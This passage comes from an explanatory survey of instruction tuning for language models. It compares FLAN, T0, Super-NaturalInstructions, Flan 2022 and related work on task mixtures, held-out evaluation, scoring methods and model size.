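| Time for one run | about 60 hours on 128 TPU v3 cores | 27 hours on 512 TPU v3 cores | 4 hours on 256 TPU v3 cores |

FLAN and T0 also both use Adafactor, an optimizer designed to save memory, and limit inputs to 1,024 tokens and answers to 256. Many examples are much shorter than that, so both projects pack several into one sequence to avoid wasting computation. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on summarization but did not evaluate it on that task, because the average input in most summarization datasets exceeds the input limit.

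Wei and colleagues use the final version of the model, while Sanh and colleagues save versions during training and keep the one that scores highest on validation examples from the training datasets. Sanh and colleagues therefore choose their model without using any examples from held-out tasks.

FLAN's tuning uses far less text than its pretraining. Its 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens total about 246 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion used to pretrain its base model. T0's tuning uses about 50 times as many tokens as FLAN's, but that is only about 1% of the 1.1 trillion on which T5+LM trained. So little text is unlikely to teach a model most of what it needs to translate or answer questions, which fits the earlier idea that the base model already has much of the skill. The token count does not prove this, though, because labeled answers teach a model much more per token than web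 text does.

### More tasks or more examples

The evidence favors extending a collection with new kinds of task, or with more datasets for the kinds it already covers, over adding more examples from its existing datasets.

Wei and colleagues held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions without a passage. They trained FLAN on one to seven of the remaining clusters, adding those with the most datasets first. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which contributed little. It had not leveled off at seven clusters. They always added the clusters in the same order, so we can't tell from this experiment which helped most. Each new cluster also added datasets, and the gain from using more datasets per cluster, described earlier, suggests that variety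 within a cluster helps too.

Sanh and colleagues compared T0, trained on 39 datasets, with two versions trained on more. T0+ adds datasets on which OpenAI had evaluated GPT-3, for a total of 49. T0++ also adds most of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding tasks, for a total of 55. Median accuracy rose on all five held-out datasets with each addition. This is consistent with FLAN's result, but all five datasets test natural language inference. The added datasets were also established benchmarks, not a random selection, so their quality or subject may have mattered as well as their number.

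Wang and colleagues measured the effect over a much wider range, training a 3-billion-parameter T5 on random subsets of up to 757 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and testing it on 119 others. The ROUGE-L score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 400 tasks to 800 helps about as much as going from 40 to 80. They found a similar pattern for model size, so adding tasks can partly substitute for using a larger model.

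Super-NaturalInstructions varied the number of examples per task and found that performance stopped improving at 64. For 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples, while the full collection has 5 million. The models trained for two passes over the data, so adding tasks also lengthened training. But longer training probably does not explain the gain from more tasks, since adding examples lengthened training too and did not help beyond 64 per task.

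The figure of 64 training examples per task may not carry over to other collections. Wang and colleagues' prompts contained a full definition and two solved examples, which gave the model a good deal of information about the task. A model trained on one-sentence templates has to learn more from the training examples, so it might need more of them.

For Flan 2022, Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models on anywhere from 8 tasks to the full collection of 1,836. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects that the models had not been trained on, again rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks. All but the smallest model did best with the full collection. But scores on tasks that were always in the training mixture peaked when it contained around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, though less in larger models.

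Longpre and colleagues warn that adding the same number of tasks may not always help by the same amount. They count all tasks equally, but performance may stop improving when too many tasks come from one source, such as Super-NaturalInstructions.

### What each part of Flan 2022 contributes

Most comparisons between the early projects involve different base models as well as different data. Longpre and colleagues removed this problem by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5+LM on each collection. They also retrained it on Flan 2022 with one component removed at a time:

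- chain-of-thought data, in which the answers include the steps of reasoning
- reversed tasks
- balancing, meaning the chosen weights for the different sources
- few-shot prompts, which contain two, three or five solved examples

The researchers tested the models on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM, a large Google model, had scored below human raters. Flan 2022 contains neither benchmark, and they removed MMLU tasks from its Super-NaturalInstructions portion. Each cell gives the zero-shot score followed by the few-shot score.

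| Training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, complete | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| All datasets in P3 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
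| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

Reversed tasks had the largest effect on zero-shot MMLU, where removing them lowered the score by 8.6 points. On eight datasets from the training mixture, the zero-shot average was 73.8 with or without them. Reversed tasks therefore seem to help a model generalize, even when they don't improve its performance on the tasks it was trained on.

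The earlier collections already contained some reversed tasks, so Longpre and colleagues wrote new ones only for the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data. For example, the model might receive code and have to write the question that it solves. They added three reversed examples for every ten regular ones. For the chain-of-thought data, they rearranged the question, answer and explanation in every possible way, so in some of the new tasks the model has to explain a given answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from extra practice in reasoning rather than from reversal itself.

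Chain-of-thought data helped even when the test prompts did not ask for reasoning steps. Removing it lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 8.0 points zero-shot and 9.3 few-shot, although it covers far fewer tasks than FLAN's 2021 data or Super-NaturalInstructions. Removing it had a larger effect when the prompts did ask for reasoning, lowering the few-shot score from 35.2 to 12.0.

### Choosing weights for the sources

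The ablation also suggests that balancing matters, since removing it lowered all four scores in the table by between 4.9 and 15.0 points. Balancing sets each collection's share of the training, however many datasets or tasks the collection contains, whereas the caps in FLAN and T0 apply to individual datasets. By Longpre and colleagues' count, Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022, or about 85%, but it gets only 25% of the weight. FLAN's 2021 data, together with the new dialogue and programming tasks, gets 46%, and P3 gets 28%.

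To find these weights, Longpre and colleagues started with an equal mixture and left out one source at a time. The MMLU score fell most, from 47.3 to 44.7, without the part of P3 that FLAN's data does not already cover. It fell to 45.7 without FLAN's 2021 data, the next largest drop, and only to 47.1 without the dialogue data. They used this ranking to narrow the options and then chose the weights using their own judgment.

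This procedure makes MMLU a less independent test, because its scores helped determine the weights. The large gains on BIG-Bench Hard are better evidence, since the researchers did not rank the sources by that benchmark. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the experiment that left out sources, moving from equal weights to the chosen ones raised MMLU by 0.8 points, from 47.3 to 48.1, whereas the zero-shot gain in the ablation was 4.9 points. Longpre and colleagues report a single score for each version of the mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

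### Mixing prompts with and without examples

Researchers had mostly trained each model on one kind of prompt, such as zero-shot prompts for T0 and prompts with solved examples for Tk-Instruct. Ouyang and colleagues mixed the two for InstructGPT but did not test the effect. Longpre and colleagues found that training on both kinds improved performance on each, although they had expected a small model to do somewhat worse at each.

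The few-shot gain is easier to understand. The model trained without few-shot prompts scored 47.3 on MMLU when the test prompts had no examples and 38.7 when they did, probably because it had never seen a prompt with examples in training. The model trained on P3 fell further, from 46.1 to 34.1. When training included both kinds of prompt, adding examples to the test prompts raised the score slightly, from 50.3 to 52.4.

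Training on few-shot prompts also improved zero-shot performance, by 3.0 points on MMLU, though the reason is less obvious. When Longpre and colleagues varied the proportions, a mix with as little as 5% few-shot prompts gave a large zero-shot improvement. Including at least 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot performance too. The best results came somewhere between 10% and 90% few-shot, so the exact ratio seems less important than having some of each.

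Longpre and colleagues do not establish why including few-shot prompts in training helps. Few-shot prompts may help by making the inputs more varied, so that the model relies less on any one layout. The templates also varied in where the instruction appears, what separates the examples and how the answer choices look. Longpre and colleagues report that such changes repeatedly helped during development, though they ran no dedicated experiment. Solved examples also show the form of the answer, which may help the model connect an instruction with the right kind of answer.

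Mixing in few-shot prompts does not help on every test, although the few-shot gains are large and consistent. The model trained without few-shot prompts had a slightly higher zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard (27.6 against 26.2) and a higher zero-shot average on five reasoning datasets (38.9 against 35.8).

It also helps to leave examples out of some training prompts, because a model that always sees them in training does slightly worse without them. Wang and colleagues trained one model on task definitions alone and another on definitions that always came with two solved examples. When the test prompt contained only a definition, the first scored 45.0 ROUGE-L and the second 42.1.

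### Comparison with earlier collections

With the same base model, Flan 2022 beat the best earlier collection on MMLU by 4.2 points zero-shot and 17.6 few-shot. On BIG-Bench Hard, it led by 8.5 points few-shot, but FLAN's 2021 data did slightly better zero-shot. The few-shot margins are wider partly because most of the earlier projects had designed their data for zero-shot use.

Dataset size alone does not explain the improvement. Flan 2022 includes most of the earlier data, but without reversed tasks it scored 41.7 on zero-shot MMLU, below the 46.1 that P3 reached by itself. Without balancing, Flan 2022 also scored slightly below P3.

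A comparison with OPT-IML, a collection and set of models released in December 2022, supports the same conclusion. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022. The largest OPT-IML model has 175 billion parameters and scored 49.1 zero-shot and 47.1 few-shot on MMLU, below the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on Flan 2022. The base models differ in architecture and pretraining, so the data cannot explain the whole gap. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the templates and the mixture of prompt types account for much of the part due to tuning, but they could not test this directly because the OPT-IML team did not release its processed collection.

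## Testing the model on tasks it was not trained on

FLAN, T0 and the two Natural Instructions projects differed in how they separated training tasks from new tasks, how they scored answers and which models they chose for comparison. Several of their best-known results depend on these choices.

### What counts as unseen

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from any task cluster containing that dataset. If a model has trained on one natural language inference dataset, for example, a second one does not count as unseen, because the model has already been trained on that task even though the sentences are new. Wei and colleagues note that some earlier work would count the second dataset as unseen.

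This rule requires a separate model for each cluster. The version of FLAN tested on inference was trained on translation, among other clusters, and the version tested on translation was trained on inference. Because some clusters resemble each other, Wei and colleagues also left paraphrase detection out of training when they tested inference, and left inference out when they tested paraphrase detection. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

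Sanh and colleagues trained one model, T0, and held out four kinds of task from it:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion
- word sense disambiguation, which means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

T0's developers chose natural language inference as a test task partly because most people find it intuitive without training. T0 was also not trained on any of the datasets that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3. A single model is closer to what a user would have, and it has to handle all four kinds of new task.

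The two groups disagreed about paraphrase detection, which Sanh and colleagues kept in T0's training. They argue that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, whereas inference only requires one to follow from the other. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. They also cite a result in which a model did worse at RTE when it was first trained on a paraphrase dataset.

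Other task boundaries are harder to defend, such as the one between question answering and coreference. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets can contain coreference questions, and that they could not check every dataset for them. T0's training data included Quoref, whose builders wrote its questions to require coreference, so T0's results on coreference don't measure an entirely new skill.

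Mishra and colleagues held out tasks from Natural Instructions in several ways. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for BART, which they fine-tuned on the remaining tasks each time, and for GPT-3, which they did not fine-tune. QASC is the science question dataset that supplied several of their tasks.

| Left out of training and used for testing | BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, two chosen at random from each of six categories | 32 | 24 |
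| The category of question-writing tasks | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC | 51 | 22 |
| Only the question-writing task from QASC | 56 | 33 |

Each row tests different tasks, so a lower score for BART could just mean that the tasks were harder. But GPT-3 scored 33 on both question-writing tests, which suggests that they were about equally hard. BART scored 17 when it had never trained on writing questions and 56 when it had trained on every question-writing task except one, so much of its higher score probably came from closely related training tasks. In the random split, test tasks from five of the six categories also have closely related tasks in training. The sixth category, verification, has only two tasks, and both are in the test.

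For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues picked 12 categories by hand and held out all 154 tasks in them. They also removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. Contributors often made several tasks from one dataset, so without this rule, a model that had learned to write questions about certain passages would have an advantage when deciding whether questions about those passages had an answer. The rule left 757 training tasks for the 119 English test tasks and 1,271 for the 35 test tasks involving other languages. Wang and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each test task, or 15,310 in total.

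In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) separately measured generalization to new categories of task, to new datasets in a familiar category, and to new examples from a familiar dataset. The last is the usual test in ordinary multitask learning. They also searched for 13-word sequences shared by training and test tasks, and checked by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped. They kept pairs that overlapped only because they drew on the same broad source, such as Wikipedia, and that had unrelated answers.

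All these rules concern fine-tuning, and the base model's pretraining text may still have contained test examples. Wei and colleagues found that two rounds of ANLI overlapped almost completely with FLAN's pretraining text, but nearly always in the passage and not in the sentence to be judged. Among the datasets without such near-total overlap, scores were more than 1% lower on non-overlapping examples than on the full test only for PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, and ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a sentence about a news story. Sanh and colleagues found matches in T0's pretraining text for about 9% of HellaSwag examples and about 5% of the hypotheses in RTE, many of them short facts like "Paris is the capital of France."

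Searches like these find copied text but miss reworded versions of the same question. They also can't rule out that the model saw the same kind of task in pretraining, since web pages contain many translations and trivia quizzes. In all of these projects, "unseen" means only that the task was not used in fine-tuning.

### Scoring the answers

FLAN and T0 both use rank classification when a task has a fixed set of answers. An invented example shows how much a model can lose by splitting its probability among several ways of saying "yes". Suppose the right answer is "yes", and a model gives these probabilities:

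| Possible answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| yes | 0.20 |
| correct | 0.15 |
| that's right | 0.10 |
| true | 0.10 |
| no | 0.30 |
| anything else | 0.15 |

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, other positive answers 0.35 in total, and "no" 0.30. Rank classification compares only "yes" with "no", so it picks "no" and marks the model wrong, even though the model favors a positive answer. FLAN lists the answer options in the prompt. If that list leads the model to move most of the positive probability to "yes", rank classification marks the same judgment right.

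The length of an answer can also distort the ranking. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.03 and a ten-token answer about 0.001. Some researchers correct for this, but Sanh and colleagues did not, for simplicity. The correction makes little difference when the options are "yes" and "no", but it could matter more in sentence completion, where the options are whole sentences.

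Wang et al. and Mishra et al. let the model write its answer freely instead of choosing from given options, and compare the result with a reference answer using ROUGE-L. Wang et al. consider this more realistic because it doesn't require knowing the possible answers in advance. Scores can also fall lower, since a model that writes freely can score close to zero, while one that always picks one of two options will be right about half the time by luck.

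ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. It usually divides the length of this series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into one score. If the reference is "yes", the answer "correct" scores 0, and "yes" followed by 99 unrelated words scores about 2 out of 100.

The opposite error happens when a task calls for a small change. In one Natural Instructions task, the model receives a sentence with a blank that stands for one of two people, and must change a word or two so that the blank stands for the other person. In one example, the reference answer only changes "chaotic" to "efficient". A model that copied the sentence unchanged would fail the task but still score about 93. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for rewriting and error correction tasks.

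Super-NaturalInstructions also presents evidence that ROUGE-L works reasonably well when averaged over many tasks. On task types that usually involve classification, its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. Crowdworkers also compared models' answers with the reference answers on ten examples from each of 60 tasks. They rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time, and across the models these ratings had a 0.998 correlation with ROUGE-L. Correlations this high are easier to get when comparing only a few models that differ widely in performance. The human ratings support using ROUGE-L to rank such models, but they are weak evidence about small differences or any one task.

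### FLAN against GPT-3 and against its own base model

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 has more parameters (175 billion against 137 billion). It also beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For both counts, Wei and colleagues used the template that scored best on each dataset's development set (labeled examples set aside for such choices). They also report the average over all templates to estimate performance with a typical instruction.

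Some of FLAN's lead over zero-shot GPT-3 does not depend on choosing a template. Averaged across templates, FLAN scored higher in all six translation tests, though only narrowly from English to German (25.4 against 24.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100). Few-shot GPT-3 still did better than FLAN in most of the six.

Comparing FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, shows more about what the tuning did. Each FLAN score in the table is an average over templates, from a model that had not trained on that kind of task. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SST-2 contains movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

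| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first three rows, FLAN without examples does almost exactly as well as the base model with examples. This fits the earlier suggestion that tuning mostly teaches a model to apply skills it already has. The pattern is different for inference on ANLI, where examples didn't improve the base model's score but tuning on other kinds of task raised it by 8 points. That gain didn't extend to SNLI, an inference dataset that asks about descriptions of photographs, where FLAN averaged 43.0 and the base model reached 54.7 with examples.

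### T0's results

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, all but HellaSwag and Winogrande, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Sanh and colleagues compared T0's median score over all their prompts with the one score that OpenAI had published for each dataset. They suspected that OpenAI had tried several prompts before choosing one, which would make the comparison favor GPT-3.

T0's performance varied widely across the 9 datasets. Its median accuracy was 90.8% on COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and 81.2% on RTE. It was only 57.2% on the word sense dataset, where guessing gives 50%, and 39.4% on the second round of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. On datasets like these last two, T0 can beat GPT-3 and still do little better than guessing.

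T0 also performed well compared with FLAN, which is more than ten times its size. It scored higher on CB and RTE, about the same on COPA and Story Cloze, and lower on ANLI and Winogrande. T0 and FLAN were trained from different kinds of base model, so we can't tell from this comparison which had better training data.

Sanh and colleagues then ran T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection that many researchers built to challenge language models. These tasks test novelty better than standard held-out datasets do, because their creators sought unusual skills, such as solving logic puzzles or telling facts from common misconceptions. On 13 of the 14, at least one version of T0 beat every baseline model that Google had trained for the benchmark, including some up to six times its size. The exception was StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

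Choosing the best of three versions makes this result look a little stronger than it is. T0 alone scored higher than its base model on all 14 tasks, but by less than 5 points on half of them. The score rose from 31.0% to 55.4% on putting objects in order from a set of clues, but only from 50.0% to 51.8% on judging syllogisms. T0++, which was trained on more datasets (55), scored higher than T0 on 10 of the 14 tasks, but only 43.6% on the ordering task.

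### Where tuning did not help

FLAN did better than its base model on only three of seven commonsense reasoning and coreference tasks, most of which ask the model to complete a sentence or paragraph. Most of the losses were small, such as from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande. The loss was much larger on ReCoRD, which is not one of the seven. FLAN averaged 67.8%, compared with 87.6% for its base model with one example and 90.2% for GPT-3 with none.

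Wei and colleagues suggested, based on results like these, that completion tasks need no instruction. T0's results on HellaSwag support this suggestion, since its score rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions. The first score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the second is about the same as FLAN's, so the instructions had been keeping the model from using an ability it had.

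This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Story Cloze also involves choosing the right ending to a text, yet FLAN improved on its base model from 79.5% to 92.2% on that task, and T0 did very well with instructions in the prompt. On Winogrande, removing the instructions raised T0's accuracy only from about 60% to 62%. Something other than the form of the task must explain why the results on Story Cloze and HellaSwag differ, and neither group identified it.

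Sanh and colleagues also left LAMBADA, a completion dataset in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, out of their count. On the standard version, T0 scored 18.7% and a GPT-3 of similar size scored 72.5%. T0 reached 40.5% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt and the variant of the data that OpenAI had used. They excluded LAMBADA because the model has to produce a word instead of choosing one, and because OpenAI estimated that 57% of the test examples were in GPT-3's training data. Including it would have made the count 9 of 12.

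### BART against GPT-3

In the random split of Natural Instructions, BART scored 32 and GPT-3 scored 24, although GPT-3 has about 1,200 times as many parameters. The prompts contained the full instructions, including the negative examples. When Mishra and colleagues removed the negative examples, BART's score rose to 35 and GPT-3's rose to 44.

BART had trained on prompts with negative examples, so it had a chance to learn what they were for. GPT-3 had not been trained this way on these tasks and may have imitated the bad answers along with the good ones. Whatever the cause, the first result mostly shows that this kind of prompt worked badly for GPT-3. It is not evidence that a small tuned model is generally better at new tasks.

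For the comparison, Mishra and colleagues used davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. In their small test on two datasets, the original GPT-3 did much worse than this version. They also left the engine's output limit at its default of 16 tokens, which would cut off many full sentences. For example, the task of altering a sentence requires an answer of at least 15 words, and words often take more than one token.

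Neither model came close to the average score of 66 that Mishra and colleagues got by training a separate BART on each test task. In one of the errors they examined, the cross-task BART was given the fact that graduations are used for measuring the volume of substances, and it wrote the question "How many substances are there in volume?" An answer like this can still earn some ROUGE-L points for the words it shares with the reference question.

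### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

On the held-out English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 ROUGE-L and InstructGPT scored 52.1, although Tk-Instruct has 11 billion parameters and InstructGPT has 175 billion. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, which contained the task definition and two solved examples, so the headline scores are all few-shot rather than zero-shot.

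*Self-Instruct* (2022), a paper on generating instruction data with a language model, later ran the same 119 tasks with the definition alone.

| Model | Definition and two examples | Definition only |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 74.3 | |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| T0 | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| T5+LM, untuned | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| Copying the answer from a solved example | 28.5 | |

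Without examples, Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.2. Examples also made a difference in Wang and colleagues' own experiments with a smaller T5, where a version trained and tested with definitions alone scored 45.0 and one trained and tested with definitions plus two examples scored 54.3.

GPT-3's ROUGE-L score falls far more without examples in the prompt, from 45.0 to 6.8. According to *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 without examples usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop, and long answers sharply lower ROUGE-L scores. How much tuning appears to improve on GPT-3 therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt contains examples.

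The 74.3 in the top row is an estimate of the ceiling, which Wang and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning T5 on 1,000 examples from each test task. The bottom row gives a floor, the score for copying an answer from the prompt, which for classification amounts to guessing. Copying scores 28.5, and T0 scores only 3.8 points more, at 32.3. On the 35 tasks involving other languages, copying scores 50.3, GPT-3 51.3 and InstructGPT 52.8. Only the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct, at 66.1, scored clearly above the floor on these tasks, where the ceiling was 94.0.

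The result does not establish that Tk-Instruct is better than InstructGPT in general. Wang and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on only 20 examples per task, to save money. They also could not find out whether InstructGPT's training data overlapped with the test, and any overlap would have favored InstructGPT. Most importantly, Tk-Instruct had been trained on 757 other tasks from the same collection, in the same format. *Self-Instruct* attributes the strong scores of models trained on this data to test instructions that resemble the training instructions in style and formatting.

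An experiment in the same paper separates the effect of the data from that of the base model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from T0's training data, and separately on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. With definitions only, the version trained on T0's data scored 37.9 and the version trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5. InstructGPT scored 40.8, higher than the version trained on T0's data, even though the format was unfamiliar to it.

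### Transfer between instruction styles

The comparison also helps explain T0's poor results. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the unfamiliar style of the prompts, and the solved examples seem to be part of the problem. Adding examples to the definitions raised the untuned T5+LM's score by 4.5 points but lowered T0's by 0.8, probably because T0 had trained only on prompts without examples. T0 scored 7.4 points above T5+LM with definitions alone, but only 2.1 points above it with examples added.

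The expected form of the answer may also affect scores. Iyer and colleagues show how different collections present the same item from COPA, in which someone sets off a bomb and the model has to choose the effect. In FLAN's version and in one from PromptSource, the correct answer is the sentence "The bomb exploded." In Super-NaturalInstructions it is "1". A model that tends to write out the answer, as T0 does, might choose the right event and still score zero. Because the task definition asks for "1" or "2", this would be a failure to follow the instruction, not a failure to understand cause and effect.

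T0 thus generalized much better to new tasks than to new ways of giving instructions. The same could be true of Tk-Instruct, since nearly all of its tests used the format it had trained on. Both kinds of generalization matter in practice, because users don't write requests in the format of any training collection.

Later researchers moved toward the stricter version of this test. *Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* (2023) classes earlier systems such as Tk-Instruct as few-shot because they rely on examples, and it removes the examples from the task. It also scores classification by exact match and keeps ROUGE-L for writing tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) uses the 119 English tasks with definitions only, but scores them all by ROUGE-L. A score of 50 in a recent paper may therefore be more impressive than Tk-Instruct's 62.0.

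### How to read a claim about unseen tasks

Versions of a model with similar names can differ in their training data, so it is worth first checking which datasets a particular version trained on. T0 scored 33.65% on HellaSwag, and T0+ scored 85.8% because Sanh and colleagues had added HellaSwag to T0+'s training data. The higher score therefore measures ordinary supervised learning. Similarly, T0++ scored 70.0% on the word sense dataset after training on it, against 57.2% for T0. Sanh and colleagues gray out such scores in their results, but people who quote them elsewhere may omit that warning.

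The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the tuning. On WNLI, a small inference dataset built from sentences with ambiguous pronouns, FLAN averaged 61.0% across its templates and reached 74.6% with the template that did best on the development set. Choosing that template requires labeled examples, and anyone who has them could also put some in the prompt.

The size of a gain depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues list BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, among the datasets where FLAN beat even few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin. But FLAN averaged 80.2% on BoolQ, and its base model had already scored 81.0% zero-shot. On RTE, FLAN was 14.8 points ahead of GPT-3 but only 5.0 ahead of its base model. Most of FLAN's advantage over GPT-3 on these two datasets came from its base model. The comparison between T0 and T5+LM is the best one here for judging the tuning itself,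 because Sanh and colleagues gave the same prompts to the same model before and after training.

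## How large the model has to be

In FLAN's experiments, instruction tuning made the largest models better at new tasks and the smaller ones worse. Wei and colleagues concluded that only sufficiently large models benefit. If that were true in general, the method would be of little use to anyone who cannot run a model with tens of billions of parameters. Other groups soon found gains in much smaller models, but they changed several things at once, so it is still uncertain why FLAN's smaller models got worse.

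### FLAN's experiment

Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN's base model at five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. As in their experiment on the number of clusters, they held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, and trained on the other seven clusters (about 40 datasets). Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance on the held-out clusters but worsened that of the other three.

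Wei and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, making it worse at other tasks. A large model would also use some capacity on the training tasks, but it would learn to follow instructions in the process and have enough capacity left to apply this skill to new tasks. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The FLAN experiments also included no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so if there is a threshold, it could be anywhere in that range. The choice of held-out tasks may also have contributed to the smaller models' losses. Even at 137 billion parameters, tuning hardly changed the scores on COPA and HellaSwag, two of the four commonsense datasets. When there is so little to gain, slightly weakening a model's ability to continue text could lower its average score.

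### Gains in smaller models

Sanh and colleagues called FLAN's result surprising because they had seen the opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on the same mixture as the 11-billion-parameter one, and it improved on held-out tasks.

Wei and colleagues mention an even smaller example, the 140-million-parameter BART from Natural Instructions, which is a third the size of their smallest model. They describe it as a promising sign that tuning on a collection of tasks helps at a smaller scale. It is weaker evidence than T0 because BART's prompts included solved examples, making it comparable to a few-shot version of FLAN, and because most of its test tasks were closely related to tasks in the training data.

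For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct from all five sizes of T5, which range from under 100 million parameters to 11 billion. The ROUGE-L score on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points, with no sign of a threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that this steady gain contradicts a claim by Xu and colleagues (2022) that size hardly matters once a model has trained on an extremely large number of tasks.

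Adding tasks had a similar effect to adding parameters. T5-large, with nearly 800 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 48.4 after training on 128. With about six times as many tasks, the smaller model nearly matched one about four times its size. This could be a good tradeoff for someone who expects to use the model heavily, since people have to write the tasks only once, but a larger model costs more every time it runs.

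The size curve is limited evidence against FLAN's result because it compares tuned models only with each other. A small tuned model could fit the curve and still score worse than it did before tuning. Wang and colleagues report scores from both before and after tuning only for the largest T5.

### Whether small models run out of capacity

If 40 tasks are enough to use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, hundreds more should make a smaller model even worse at new tasks. Longpre and colleagues' experiment tests this, because it varied the number of Flan 2022 tasks from 8 to 1,836 for each of the same five sizes of T5.

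On MMLU, only the smallest model peaked before training used the full collection of tasks. T5-base, the next size up at about 250 million parameters, was still improving when every task was included. Longpre and colleagues conclude that thousands of tasks may not have exhausted even this model's capacity.

In the grid, small models' performance on the tasks they were trained on peaked sooner than larger models' did, which looks like a limit on capacity. But performance on new tasks kept rising while performance on familiar ones fell. Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts the opposite pattern, in which a small model learns its training tasks well and loses its ability to do new ones.

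The grid does not include untuned models either, so it can't show whether tuning on a few tasks was better than no tuning. It also uses only T5 models. A decoder-only model might use its capacity differently, but it is hard to see why 40 tasks would fill that capacity when a T5 model with about a thirtieth of the parameters can benefit from 1,836.

### Architecture and pretraining

Sanh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the conflict with FLAN's results. One was that T0's prompts vary more, and the other was that T0 started from an encoder-decoder model trained first to fill gaps in text and then to continue it, whereas FLAN started from a decoder-only model trained only to continue text.

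In 2022, another BigScience group tested the second explanation on T0's own data. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, trained six models from scratch, covering three architectures and two kinds of pretraining. The architectures differ in which parts of the text the model can use when it processes a word of the prompt:

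- A causal decoder, the type used for GPT-3 and FLAN, uses only the words that come before.
- A non-causal decoder uses the whole prompt, including later words, but is otherwise the same network.
- An encoder-decoder also uses the whole prompt, and has a separate part of the network to process it.

The researchers trained each model on 168 billion tokens of web text and then on 13 billion tokens of T0's mixture. The encoder-decoders have 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion, because they matched the models on pretraining compute, not size. The table gives average accuracy on T0's 11 held-out datasets, where guessing scores 41.7%.

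| Architecture | Pretraining task | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Continue text | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder | Fill gaps | | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Continue text | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | Fill gaps | | 55.2 |
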